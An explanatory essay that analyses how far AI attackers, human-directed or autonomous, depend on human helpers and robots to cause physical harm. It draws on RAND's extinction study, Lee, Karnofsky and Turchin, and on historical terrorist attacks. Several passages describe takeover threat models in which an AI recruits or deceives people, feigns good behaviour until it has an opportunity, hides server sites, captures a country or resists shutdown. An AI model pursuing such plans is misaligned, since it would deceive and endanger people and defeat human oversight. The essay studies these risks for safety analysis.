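# Do AI attackers need human hands? How software depends on people and robots to cause physical harm

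## What does it mean for an AI attacker to need human hands?

A program can send a message, move money or write out instructions, but it has no body with which to lift, carry, mix or build anything. Some people conclude that an AI system could never cause large-scale physical harm without human help. The usual reply is that anything with an internet connection and some money can pay a person to do the physical work.

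Both statements are true but incomplete. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson make the first when they write, about robots and the economy rather than attacks, that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accept this but think it offers little protection. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book, they answer that an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people for help, and they point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. People still disagree about the size of the obstacle, which depends on how many people a harmful plan needs, how easily an AI could get them, how many would have to know the purpose, and how soon machines could replace them.

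### Attackers and intermediaries

An AI attacker can be a person who uses AI to do harm (a human-directed attack) or an AI system that pursues harm without a person's direction (an autonomous attack). Both kinds of attack are likely to involve AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a messaging service.

A physical action is any step of a plan that moves or changes something in the material world. An intermediary is a person who performs such a step for an AI attacker. Intermediaries can be unwitting, like a driver who delivers a sealed box without knowing what it is for, or accomplices, like a driver who knows the purpose and delivers it anyway.

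An attack counts as autonomous if no person directs it, even if many people help carry it out. A rogue AI that hires two hundred helpers is still running an autonomous attack. If one person plans an attack with a chatbot's help, the attack is human-directed because that person is in charge.

Public argument about AI catastrophe already divides roughly along this line. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer from September, sorts expert fears into two paths, people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) wrote the same month that he worried less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others.

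The need for human hands mainly constrains an AI acting alone. A human attacker can already walk into a shop, sign for a parcel and look at what he has made, so he is more likely to need AI for knowledge and planning. An autonomous AI has to find a helper before it can do anything physical. This difference shrinks as plans get bigger. If a plan takes twenty people, a lone human has to recruit nineteen and an AI has to recruit twenty, which is nearly the same problem.

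Some scenarios are hard to classify. The Axios explainer describes a possible scenario in which a rogue AI develops weapons for "nefarious actors", so the AI supplies the design and people do the physical work. Whether that is an autonomous attack with human accomplices or a human-directed attack with AI as a tool depends on who set the aim.

### Sorting extinction scenarios by intent

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to lay out such scenarios. It classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by whether the killing was intended and by whom or what, not by how many people take part. Each scenario goes into the first of five categories that it fits: unintentional, or intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself.

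Three of these (states, institutions, individuals) are human-directed in the sense used here, and the last is autonomous. The unintentional category is not an attack. In the story that illustrates it, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve, though no one planned it.

The stories help show where an AI attacker needs human hands, because in each one Critch and Tsimerman have to explain how something physical gets done. Their story for the AI category involves nearly every kind of helper. A social media AI emails a robotics company and asks for drones and humanoids to entertain its viewers, and the company, suspecting nothing, provides them at a discount. The AI then has a robot carry a bag of cash to an employee of another firm, who hands over a copy of a more powerful system. A war follows, in which a sizeable minority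 of humans fights on the AI side. The machines turn on the survivors only when a private fleet of robots can run a whole economy. So even in the one category where no human wants everyone dead, people do essential work until close to the end. The stories are illustrations of what could happen and include no estimate of how likely any of it is.

### Three kinds of dependence

An AI attacker may need people to carry out the harm. It may also need them afterwards to follow the harm up, for instance by reaching survivors. And if the AI is to outlast its own attack, it needs people to replace failed hardware and keep the power on. Arguments about AI and catastrophe often treat these three needs as one, but which of them apply depends on how much harm is at issue.

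Mass-casualty harm means deaths on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks or above. Extinction is a much higher bar. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes how his team of three studied whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not consider whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show an extinction threat, and came to think that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not quite impossible.

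Vermeer lists four things the AI would need. It would have to:

- adopt extinction as an objective;
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- persuade humans to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- carry on without humans to support it, since killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Human help and control of physical systems are both part of carrying out the harm. The last item covers the follow-up and the upkeep.

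A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, by Vermeer's figures, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attacker bent on extinction would therefore have to reach more than 99 in every 100 of those survivors, who would be scattered and trying to isolate themselves. The team judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, even if it used the whole world stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads. Reaching survivors would take physical work across the entire planet after wages, transport and phone networks had stopped working, so an AI that had relied on hired help would find it very hard to hire anyone.

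An attacker who wants to kill thousands of people may not need to pursue survivors or replace the people who run data centres. The staff would still come to work and keep the data centres running. That leaves only the first of the three kinds of dependence. Vermeer's team said that a global catastrophe or a societal collapse was not enough for their purposes, so people who cite their finding as reassurance about attacks short of extinction are misreading it.

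Upkeep also differs from the other two in that it gives the attacker a reason not to start an attack, rather than physically stopping one. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that collects answers to skeptics, records the argument that an AI would probably not turn against people while it depended on them to maintain its servers and power. The argument is decent for an AI that plans ahead and wants to go on existing. It does not apply to a human who uses AI to attack, or to an AI whose goal does not require its own survival, and it is weaker against a limited attack that leaves the power grid staffed.

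An AI without this last dependence would be what Ajeya Cotra, of the research organisation METR, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and supporting machinery that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considers this plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, believes it might never happen.

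### Routes to physical action

*What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023) includes among its conditions that the software have access, "directly or indirectly", to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people. Most of the disagreement is about indirect access. There are five main routes.

An attacker can misuse a cyber-physical system (a machine or plant controlled by software, such as a power grid, a car or a robot) that is already online. The attacker can also hire workers for tasks that look ordinary. It can deceive strangers about what a task is for, even unintentionally. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. It can persuade people to become accomplices through argument, money, threats or loyalty. Or it can operate robots, which a company might hand over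 willingly or the attacker might hijack.

Each way for an AI attacker to act physically has different weak points. A hired worker can get suspicious and call the police. An accomplice is harder to find, but the attacker can tell them the whole plan. A hijacked machine won't alert the police, but it can only do what its builders equipped it to do.

### A harmless example

A real, harmless project illustrates how these steps work in practice. AI Digest runs the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue goals in public view. In June 2026, AI Digest told four of the agents to organise an event that people could attend in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) summarises what followed. A Claude model wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. An experienced event organiser, Larissa Schiavo, assisted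 the agents.

| Step | Who did it | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the concept, pick one of two venues | Agents | No |
| Sign the rental agreement | Schiavo | It needs a legal person |
| Write the schedule, signs and guest instructions | Agents | No |
| Build web apps for guests to use on their phones | Agents | No |
| Buy supplies, get the signs printed | Schiavo | Yes, though deliveries could cover part of it |
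| Test the microphones, projector and Wi-Fi | Schiavo | Yes |
| Welcome the guests | Agents, by synthetic speech | Only to set up the speakers |
| Host the evening and help at the tables | Schiavo and two friends | Yes |

Fifteen people came, out of more than seventy who had said they would. The signature in the second row is easy to overlook. Signing a contract takes no physical strength, but the owner of a hall wants a person who can be held to it, so better robots would not remove this need for people.

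The agents also had trouble recognizing objects. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another called it cloth or a strap, and a third called it a blank white rectangle. An attacker who works through other people has to check that they did the job, and an agent that cannot identify what is in the room has to rely on what they report.

The Village had tried this a year earlier. In June 2025, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, agents set out to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written, and 23 came. The agents had no phone and no money, though one of them made up a budget, and a venue they approached cost $7,500. They held the event in a public park after AI Digest told them to stop looking for a hall. Schiavo, who had answered an agent's post on Twitter, ran that event too. Over the following year, the agents' desk work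 improved so much that they built working software for the guests, but Schiavo still had nearly as many jobs to do.

AI agents sometimes found human helpers by luck. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that the agents' formal requests for help with a park clean-up in February 2026 got no replies. But 13 people signed up after seeing the project online, and one enthusiast in Philadelphia cleaned a park unprompted. These volunteers liked the cause and knew that AI agents were behind it. An attacker has to hide its cause or find people who share it, so the volunteers' goodwill is poor evidence of how easily an attacker could recruit.

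### Manpower and knowledge

Forecasts depend heavily on what held past attackers back. If most of them failed because they didn't know how to carry out their plans, an AI that supplies the knowledge raises the danger quickly. If they knew enough but had too few people, better advice changes less, and the danger depends more on whether AI can supply people too.

Holden Karnofsky estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes a system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person can do working remotely and takes far more computing power to train than to run. To address the AI's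 lack of a body, Karnofsky suggests imagining a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, since they could recruit allies, earn money and operate robots from a distance.

None of those hundreds of millions could do physical work, however. "Manpower" includes both office work and physical work, and AI affects them differently. Some people in any organisation plan, recruit, translate, keep accounts and follow up with colleagues who stop responding. AI can already do much of this, which gives a human attacker something like an office staff without having to trust anyone in it. Other people drive, carry, assemble and stand guard. AI can replace them only through the five routes, and how well that works depends on how many willing or deceived helpers a large number of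 AI recruiters could find before one of those helpers raised the alarm.

A forecast based only on what attackers know will overestimate the risk from plots that need many people to do physical work. Assuming that software can't supply any of the labor will lead to underestimates, especially for a lone attacker whose plan requires a lot of office work but only one person's physical work.

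## Why do skeptics think software cannot cause mass harm by itself?

A skeptic can believe that AI will become extremely intelligent. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Ajeya Cotra, expects computers to match people at mental work and perhaps surpass them, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will one day improve their own code. But in his 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, he argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He calls this view physicalism. He calls the opposing view singularism, which holds that a superintelligent AI could kill us all, so our safety depends on giving it the right goals.

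### Szilard and the layers of tools

Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could produce a powerful new kind of bomb, but he could not build one himself. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project, which followed, employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Harry Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need a great deal of help to build it, and might well lose control of it afterwards.

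Lee makes the same point about nanotechnology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI might create tiny machines that copy themselves and spread across the world before anyone noticed. Lee was surprised that Bostrom spent less than three pages on the concrete details of a takeover. A 2006 scientific review found that nobody could reliably predict whether such machines were feasible, and Lee knew of no meaningful progress since. The closest existing technology is the computer chip, which has features a few atoms wide, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. If self-copying machines are possible at all, the first ones would probably require many skilled engineers and large laboratories, which an AI would struggle to assemble in secret.

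Both examples rest on the claim that intelligence made humans powerful mainly by letting them form larger societies, in which some people could specialise in mining or metalwork and, much later, in aircraft carriers or satellites. Lee imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years. The expert would not come to dominate the local Neanderthals, because he would starve, or they would kill him, long before he could make a gun. Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who said of the tools of modern industry that "every one of those tools relies on another layer of tools below them". People with their own skills and equipment build, run and repair each layer, so a plan that looks short on paper may depend on the work of thousands.

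However, an attacker would not have to recruit most of those thousands. The time traveller fails because the world around him has no factories, couriers or shops, but an AI would start in a world where all of these serve anyone who pays. Lee's point about layers of tools is strongest against a weapon that nobody makes yet, because an attacker would have to create new layers to produce it, and much weaker against a plan that uses things already on sale.

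Szilard had an idea and no means of carrying it out, yet the bomb existed six years after he wrote to President Roosevelt. He lost control of it, which would matter to an AI that wanted to rule the world but might not matter to an attacker who only wanted somebody to use the weapon. Still, Szilard had the help of Einstein's signature and a world war, and the government had strong reasons to want what he offered.

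### An AI that kills its maintainers

Lee's last argument was that AI depends on infrastructure that people maintain. Electricity, phone networks and online services seem automatic to users because large staffs constantly make repairs. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. Robots could not replace these workers, because most industrial robots in 2023 did one job in one factory, few if any could mend an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and robots also need people to repair them. Lee accepted that this might change within a few decades, but concluded that any AI takeover would be gradual enough for people to change course.

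Lee uses this argument against the other scenario in Bostrom's book, in which an AI creates a virus to wipe out humanity. He grants that an AI could conceivably trick someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory and, for the sake of argument, that the virus could kill everyone. But he objects that the AI would then lose the people who keep its data centres running.

In the scenario that worries many people most, the leading skeptic expects the AI's interest in its own survival, rather than its lack of hands, to prevent the harm. That interest does not restrain a human attacker or an AI that plans a limited attack.

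### Keeping physical assets in human hands

Lee thinks limiting what a hostile AI can do would be easier than stopping hostile AIs from existing. He expects there to be billions of intelligent AIs with all sorts of goals. Terrorists, criminals, bored teenagers and foreign governments will build some of them, and those AIs will behave badly because their makers want them to. His remedy therefore covers human-directed attacks as well as autonomous ones, and he points out that most of it would be sensible even if no AI ever went rogue.

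The remedy is for people to keep firm control of the physical world. Operators of power plants and pipelines would put safety-critical computers on a physically separate network, controlled by workers on site. Security engineers call this an air gap. Armed forces would keep human operators in charge of drones and other weapons. Self-driving cars might have a manual override, and if nobody could secure the cars against hackers, society might limit how many were allowed on the road. Lee would apply similar caution to capable robots once they become commercially viable.

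Lee was not very worried about the danger from machines already in use. When he asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important hacks of physical facilities in the previous 15 years, the expert named a computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment, a 2015 attack that left about 200,000 Ukrainians without power for a few hours, and a ransomware attack that closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

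That sentence leaves out a wide range of harms. A blackout ten times the size of the Ukrainian one would affect two million people, and the number of deaths would depend on the weather, the hospitals' generators and, above all, how long it lasted. An event could kill thousands without threatening the species. Three cases are also weak evidence for a forecast, particularly as the attackers may not have been trying to kill anyone.

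Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives two reasons to doubt that people would keep control of physical assets for long. First, Karnofsky expects companies and governments to hand AI systems large numbers of cars, robots and perhaps military drones, because doing so is profitable. Second, he imagines AIs recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. An "AI headquarters" would then legally belong to a person who takes instructions from software, and the authorities would find it hard to spot.

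Some of RAND's own work supports Lee's caution about robots. A RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The same paper expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and suggests that existing good practice for cyber-physical systems could reduce those risks if people applied it properly. Lee recommends much the same practice, but its success depends on robot makers and plant operators following it even when it costs them money.

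### RAND's three cases

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Michael Vermeer's team. The team hypothesized that AI was not conclusively an extinction threat, and a single convincing scenario would have refuted this. To test the hypothesis, they worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate, and what would stop it. The report gives no probability of extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that he and his colleagues doubted whether such forecasts, which often fall between 0 and 10 percent by 2100, were of much use to policymakers.

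The RAND team considered three routes to nuclear war. A government might deliberately put AI into its decision chain. An AI might deceive the people in that chain with political messages that made a strike seem necessary or with faked technical data. Or an AI might take control without permission at some future point when safeguards were weak. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, says the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction. The reasons are largely physical. Vermeer writes that even if an AI aimed the weapons at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that the world has too few warheads to irradiate all its farmland.

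Pathogens worried the team more. They judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. But the AI would need people or generally capable robots to do the physical work, and it would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. By then its own infrastructure would be failing. The report says that once enough people had died, the systems AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out.

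The third case, malicious geoengineering, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it.

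Making 300 million tonnes of such a gas would take an enormous workforce. Suppose a large factory could produce a million tonnes a year. One factory would need 300 years, and a hundred factories would need three years. Someone would have to build, supply and run the factories while hiding their purpose from the staff and their emissions from international monitors.

Across the three cases, the attacks that could kill more people would also take more new physical labour. Nuclear war would take the least, because states have already built the missiles and trained the crews, but it would probably not kill everyone. The gases could kill everyone, but producing them would take an industry. Pathogens fall between the two, which may be why the team found them hardest to judge.

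The report also considers combinations of threats. A pathogen would not have to be so lethal if the attacker also used nuclear weapons against the places where people survived, and survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even so, the team thought that human extinction was implausible unless someone deliberately tried to cause it, and that anyone who tried would face major constraints.

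Vermeer rejects halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether or not an AI was behind an attack. He also supports research on AI safety.

### What if the AI takes control first?

RAND's team examined three hazards that people already know about, and a far more intelligent adversary might find another. Failing to describe a *conclusive* threat also doesn't show that the threat is small. These objections have limited force, though, because they would apply equally to any hazard and any study. A more specific objection is that RAND considered whether an AI could kill everyone with a particular weapon, but conquerors seldom need to kill everyone they conquer. An AI that gained control first could take as long as it liked over anything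 it did afterwards, including causing human extinction.

In May 1940 the German air force bombed Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered almost at once. The raid killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's some 9 million inhabitants. If an AI could force a surrender in a similar way, it could order people to keep the power on and build the machines that would one day replace them, instead of having to chase survivors while its data centres failed.

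The objection works against the claim that an AI must become independent of people before it can be a mortal danger, but it works less well against Lee. Germany needed more than a single raid to subdue the Netherlands. It had already invaded with a large army, and soldiers then occupied the country for five years. A threat works only if its targets believe that someone can carry it out, and an AI would need loyal humans, weapons or robots for that. An AI that took control first would therefore need manpower sooner.

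*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay by Alexey Turchin, tries to work through this problem in stages. Turchin thinks that many people dismiss AI risk because the standard story combines two things they consider unlikely, superintelligence and nanotechnology. He therefore imagines a world in which neither is possible, and asks how an AI could still kill everyone:

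1. The AI takes over one country with human cooperation, for example as the secret adviser to a politician who wins an election, or through a military coup. It rules through human puppets so that other countries do not notice.
2. It builds up robots in that country until it no longer needs people. These would probably include humanoid robots, because humanoids can operate machines designed for humans, and robots would build more robots. Turchin guesses that this might take about a year.
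3. It attacks the rest of the world with a combination of weapons.

The scenario answers Szilard's problem by having the AI gain control of the state it needs, along with an army, factories and workers who are used to following orders. But the second stage, as described, is very hard to believe. The robot economy would have to become comparable in size to the world economy, largely underground, without foreign governments finding out. Turchin names chip factories as the main difficulty and admits that all this could be hard to hide. A year seems far too short, and a longer period would give others more time to notice.

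Turchin also concedes that an AI that wants to outlive humans and rule the world without them needs robots of some kind that can operate independently. But he writes that an AI could kill everybody and itself without any robots, or dominate humanity without killing anyone.

### Can numbers or intelligence replace hands?

Karnofsky's argument also does not depend on superintelligence or a captured state. In his scenario, several hundred million copies of a human-level AI could earn money, rent more hardware and reach a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. They could behave well for years before fighting, while people gave them more work and equipment, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless uprisings and waits for a real opportunity. He agrees that people could hinder the AIs by trying to switch off the servers, but he expects the AIs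 to get around this by securing a few sites that outsiders would not recognise or would hesitate to attack.

Karnofsky's argument is a serious answer to Lee's claim that power needs manpower, because the AIs would supply the numbers and humans would provide the physical equipment in the ordinary course of business. But it depends heavily on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons for another essay. Lee expects billions of AIs with conflicting goals, many of them benevolent and some of them finding and fixing the weaknesses that others would exploit. If Lee is right, an enormous population of AIs would not act as one army. Neither writer has evidence that settles whether AIs would coordinate.

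Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on intelligence than on numbers. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that an AI is not really trapped on its owner's servers if it can talk to users or reach the internet, because it can then do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do. Their list of ways it could act in the physical world includes people it hires or deceives, robots, and even supporters it never sought. For example, when OpenAI turned off a flattering version of ChatGPT, so many users demanded its return that some of the company's own researchers were surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who imagine AI as confined to a computer fail to picture it being even as resourceful as they would be in its place.

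The list shows that software has ways to affect the material world, but not how much harm it can do through any of them. Users who complain about a discontinued chatbot have not built anything or hurt anyone, and hackers are limited by the equipment they can connect to. Lee would accept nearly all the items on the list, since he himself worries about hacked drones and power plants.

Lee's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over how many people a sufficiently intelligent attacker would need. Lee's example is the Manhattan Project, which needed tens of thousands of workers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". They claim that enough intelligence can find a plan that requires hardly any labour. We can't test this claim against history for superintelligence, because none has ever existed. For any less intelligent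 AI, we can judge how many people a plan needs by looking at the weapons involved and how people have made them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with skeptics that high intelligence alone does not establish that an AI is dangerous. What a system can do also depends on its autonomy, the resources it can use, the authority people have given it, its connections with other systems, and the institutions and controls around it. They write this as a formula but do not say how the factors combine, so it can be used as a checklist but not to make forecasts. They agree with pessimists that an AI can have serious effects without a robot body, although having one gives it more options.

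Of the items on their checklist, Lee's account of manpower most easily misses authority. A program with permission to run part of a factory does not have to recruit anyone, because its owner has already connected it to the machinery. If the owner requires a person to approve each action, the program does need someone's consent, but this protects people only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to refuse.

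### Do RAND's four conditions apply to smaller attacks?

RAND's team concluded that an AI would have to meet all four of their conditions to cause human extinction. Most of the conditions change, and some no longer apply, when the harm is thousands of deaths.

| RAND's condition for extinction | Autonomous attack that kills thousands | Human-directed attack that kills thousands |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Falls away, since a lesser aim is enough | Falls away, since the person supplies the aim |
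| Integration with key cyber-physical systems | Shrinks to one usable machine, or to helpers | May fall away, since the attacker has a body |
| Survival without human maintainers | Falls away | Falls away |
| Persuading or deceiving people, and avoiding detection | Remains, with fewer people and less time to hide | A lone attacker may need only secrecy |

The need to survive without maintainers is the one most clearly removed, since the maintainers would still be at work. The AI may not even need to keep running while people are dying. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, a single action could set off failures that continue without the AI doing anything more. They add that anyone who proposes such a cascade has to say what starts it, how it spreads and which safeguards fail.

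RAND's team argued that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because killing the last few survivors takes deliberate effort. But an attacker who wants revenge, money or political influence could kill a great many people without wanting to end the species, and these motives are far more common among human attackers than a desire for extinction.

To cause physical harm, an autonomous AI would still need a machine it can operate or a person who will act for it. RAND's discussion of pathogens likewise lists human help *or* capable robots as a requirement. Nuclear weapons are an exception. An AI that wanted to start a nuclear war would still have to get through some of the most closely guarded systems in the world or deceive the people in charge of them, and even Turchin considers it unlikely that nuclear forces would hand control to an AI, because they are so averse to risk.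 RAND found that some people would survive a nuclear war, but Vermeer himself calls the result cataclysmic.

The remaining requirement is to win people's help and keep the plan hidden. A scheme to heat the planet with industrial gases would have to stay secret for years among thousands of workers, while an attack with a handful of helpers has to stay secret only until it happens. That is much easier, but an autonomous AI would still have to manage it without meeting anyone in person. Lee doubts that an AI could inspire the loyalty this takes, though an attacker does not need loyalty from helpers who don't know what they are helping with.

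Autonomous AI attackers also face obstacles that are mostly not physical. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Of these, only access to real-world systems is physical. A human attacker who uses AI can do the long-term planning himself and does not need the AI to resist shutdown.

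Lee's argument about manpower applies to mass-casualty harm, but its strength depends on the plan. It rules out a lone attacker, human or artificial, who needs something like the Manhattan Project, but offers very little reassurance about a plan that two people could carry out in an existing laboratory.

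## How many people does a mass-casualty attack take?

Past attacks offer a way to check Timothy B. Lee's claim that nobody can do great harm without manpower. The table compares five. Its second column counts only the people who delivered the attack, by being at the scene or posting the letters. Everyone else involved counts as support, including people who didn't know what they were supporting.

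| Attack | Delivered it | Known support | Preparation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 1 | 1 man who helped build the bomb, 1 who knew of the plan | More than 6 months | 168 |
| Tokyo subway (Aum Shinrikyo), 1995 | 10 | An inner circle of about a dozen, some of them among the 10, plus members who staffed the cult's production sites | About 5 years | 14 |
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | 19 | At least 4 organisers and paymasters, plus al Qaeda's camps and couriers | Nearly 2 years | Almost 3,000 |
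| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 1 | None known | Days before each mailing, after a career of over 20 years | 5 |
| Nice truck attack, 2016 | 1 | 8 people convicted, none of complicity in the attack | Several months | 86 |

Only one of these attacks killed thousands. Oklahoma City and Nice are near the lower edge of mass-casualty harm, and the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters fall well below it. The table includes the last two because people often expect chemical and biological weapons to kill far more.

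The number of people involved in an attack doesn't reliably predict the number of deaths. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and killed fewer people than one man did by driving a truck into a crowd in Nice.

### Nice and Oklahoma City

On 14 July 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej Bouhlel drove a truck into a holiday crowd on the seafront in Nice. He killed 86 people and wounded more than 450 in four minutes, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *French court upholds prison sentences for two Nice attackers* (2024). He did most of the preparation himself. DW reports that he saved up for the truck, rented it and scouted the promenade.

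The number of people who helped him is harder to establish. Investigators first thought he had acted alone. A week after the attack, the Los Angeles Times' *French prosecutor says killer of 84 in Nice had accomplices* (2016) reported that five suspects faced preliminary charges, two of them for allegedly supplying the pistol he fired at police. In 2022 a Paris court convicted eight people, but prosecutors had not accused any of them of taking part or even of complicity (Pailliez, *French court sentences eight over 2016 truck attack in Nice*, 2022). According to Rudaw, the judges found that two of the eight must have known about Bouhlel's radicalism and his potential to carry out an attack. That is less than knowing the plan, so it is unclear whether even these two were accomplices in the sense used here.

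AI would have made little difference to Bouhlel, whose plan required no expertise. An autonomous AI with the same plan would have needed one person willing to drive.

The Oklahoma City bombing took more work. Timothy McVeigh parked a truck bomb outside a federal building, killing 168 people, 19 of them children. The FBI's *Terror Hits Home* says that his friend Terry Nichols helped build the bomb and that another man, Michael Fortier, knew about the plot. CBS News, citing the criminal complaint, dates the start of the conspiracy to September 1994 and describes dozens of trips across the country. Even if software had helped plan those trips, the two men would still have had to make them.

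Fortier refused to join McVeigh's attack but did not warn the police, so McVeigh's failed attempt to recruit him did not expose the plot. McVeigh had told him many details of the plan months in advance, according to the appeal court's account in *United States of America v. Michael J. Fortier* (Lucero, 2001). Fortier also sold some guns that Nichols had stolen and gave McVeigh $2,000 of the proceeds, though the government accepted that it could not trace that money to the bombing. According to the National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund, he went with McVeigh to look at the building four months before the attack. But the two had served in the army together, and strangers approached by an AI might be less likely to keep quiet.

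### What the 11 September support staff did

The 11 September attacks are the best case for studying office work, because investigators traced the money closely. Roth, Greenburg and Wille (2004) estimate in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. In the United States, the hijackers spent most of their money on flight training, travel and living expenses.

The supporters did fairly ordinary work. The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* describes how Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, an employee of a computer wholesaler in Dubai, sent the hijackers $119,500 in six transfers. When hijackers passed through Dubai, he helped them buy plane tickets and Western clothes, arranged their hotels, and taught them how to order in a fast-food restaurant. He said he had asked for an assistant because he feared the work would interfere with his job, but the investigators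 found this hard to believe. A second man in Dubai and a third in Germany also handled money. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, provided most of the funds.

Some people helped the September 11 hijackers without knowing it. A San Diego resident let one hijacker, whom he had met at a mosque, use his bank account to receive $5,000. The resident came forward soon after the attacks, and the FBI concluded that he had not knowingly helped. Another hijacker drew a salary from the United Arab Emirates' armed forces, which his brother forwarded to him. Investigators found no evidence that the brother knew about the plot.

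An AI agent could do much of what Ali did, such as booking travel, keeping accounts, sending payments and explaining unfamiliar customs over the phone. But parts of his job were physical. A courier brought him cash, which he kept at home and then carried to an exchange office. The first office he used copied his work ID, which later helped the FBI identify him. An agent that moved money electronically would not have to handle cash, but it would still need an account in somebody's name.

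If software had replaced all four organisers and paymasters, the plot would still have needed 19 of its 23 known participants. Four of those men had to learn to fly, and the other 15 had to control the passengers and crew by force. An AI in charge would have had to find 19 people willing to do this.

Al Qaeda found the hijackers through an organisation it already had, and selected and trained them in camps that existed before the plot. The Commission's investigators left those camps out of their estimate of the plot's cost. Roth and colleagues put al Qaeda's total funding at about $30 million a year. The half a million dollars spent on the plot therefore paid for only the last stage of a much larger effort, and an attacker with the same sum but no camps could not have achieved the same result.

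### Why Aum Shinrikyo mostly failed

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult, had many of the resources an attacker would want. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled about two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) counts 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries, and later counts put the deaths at 14. The cult's earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people.

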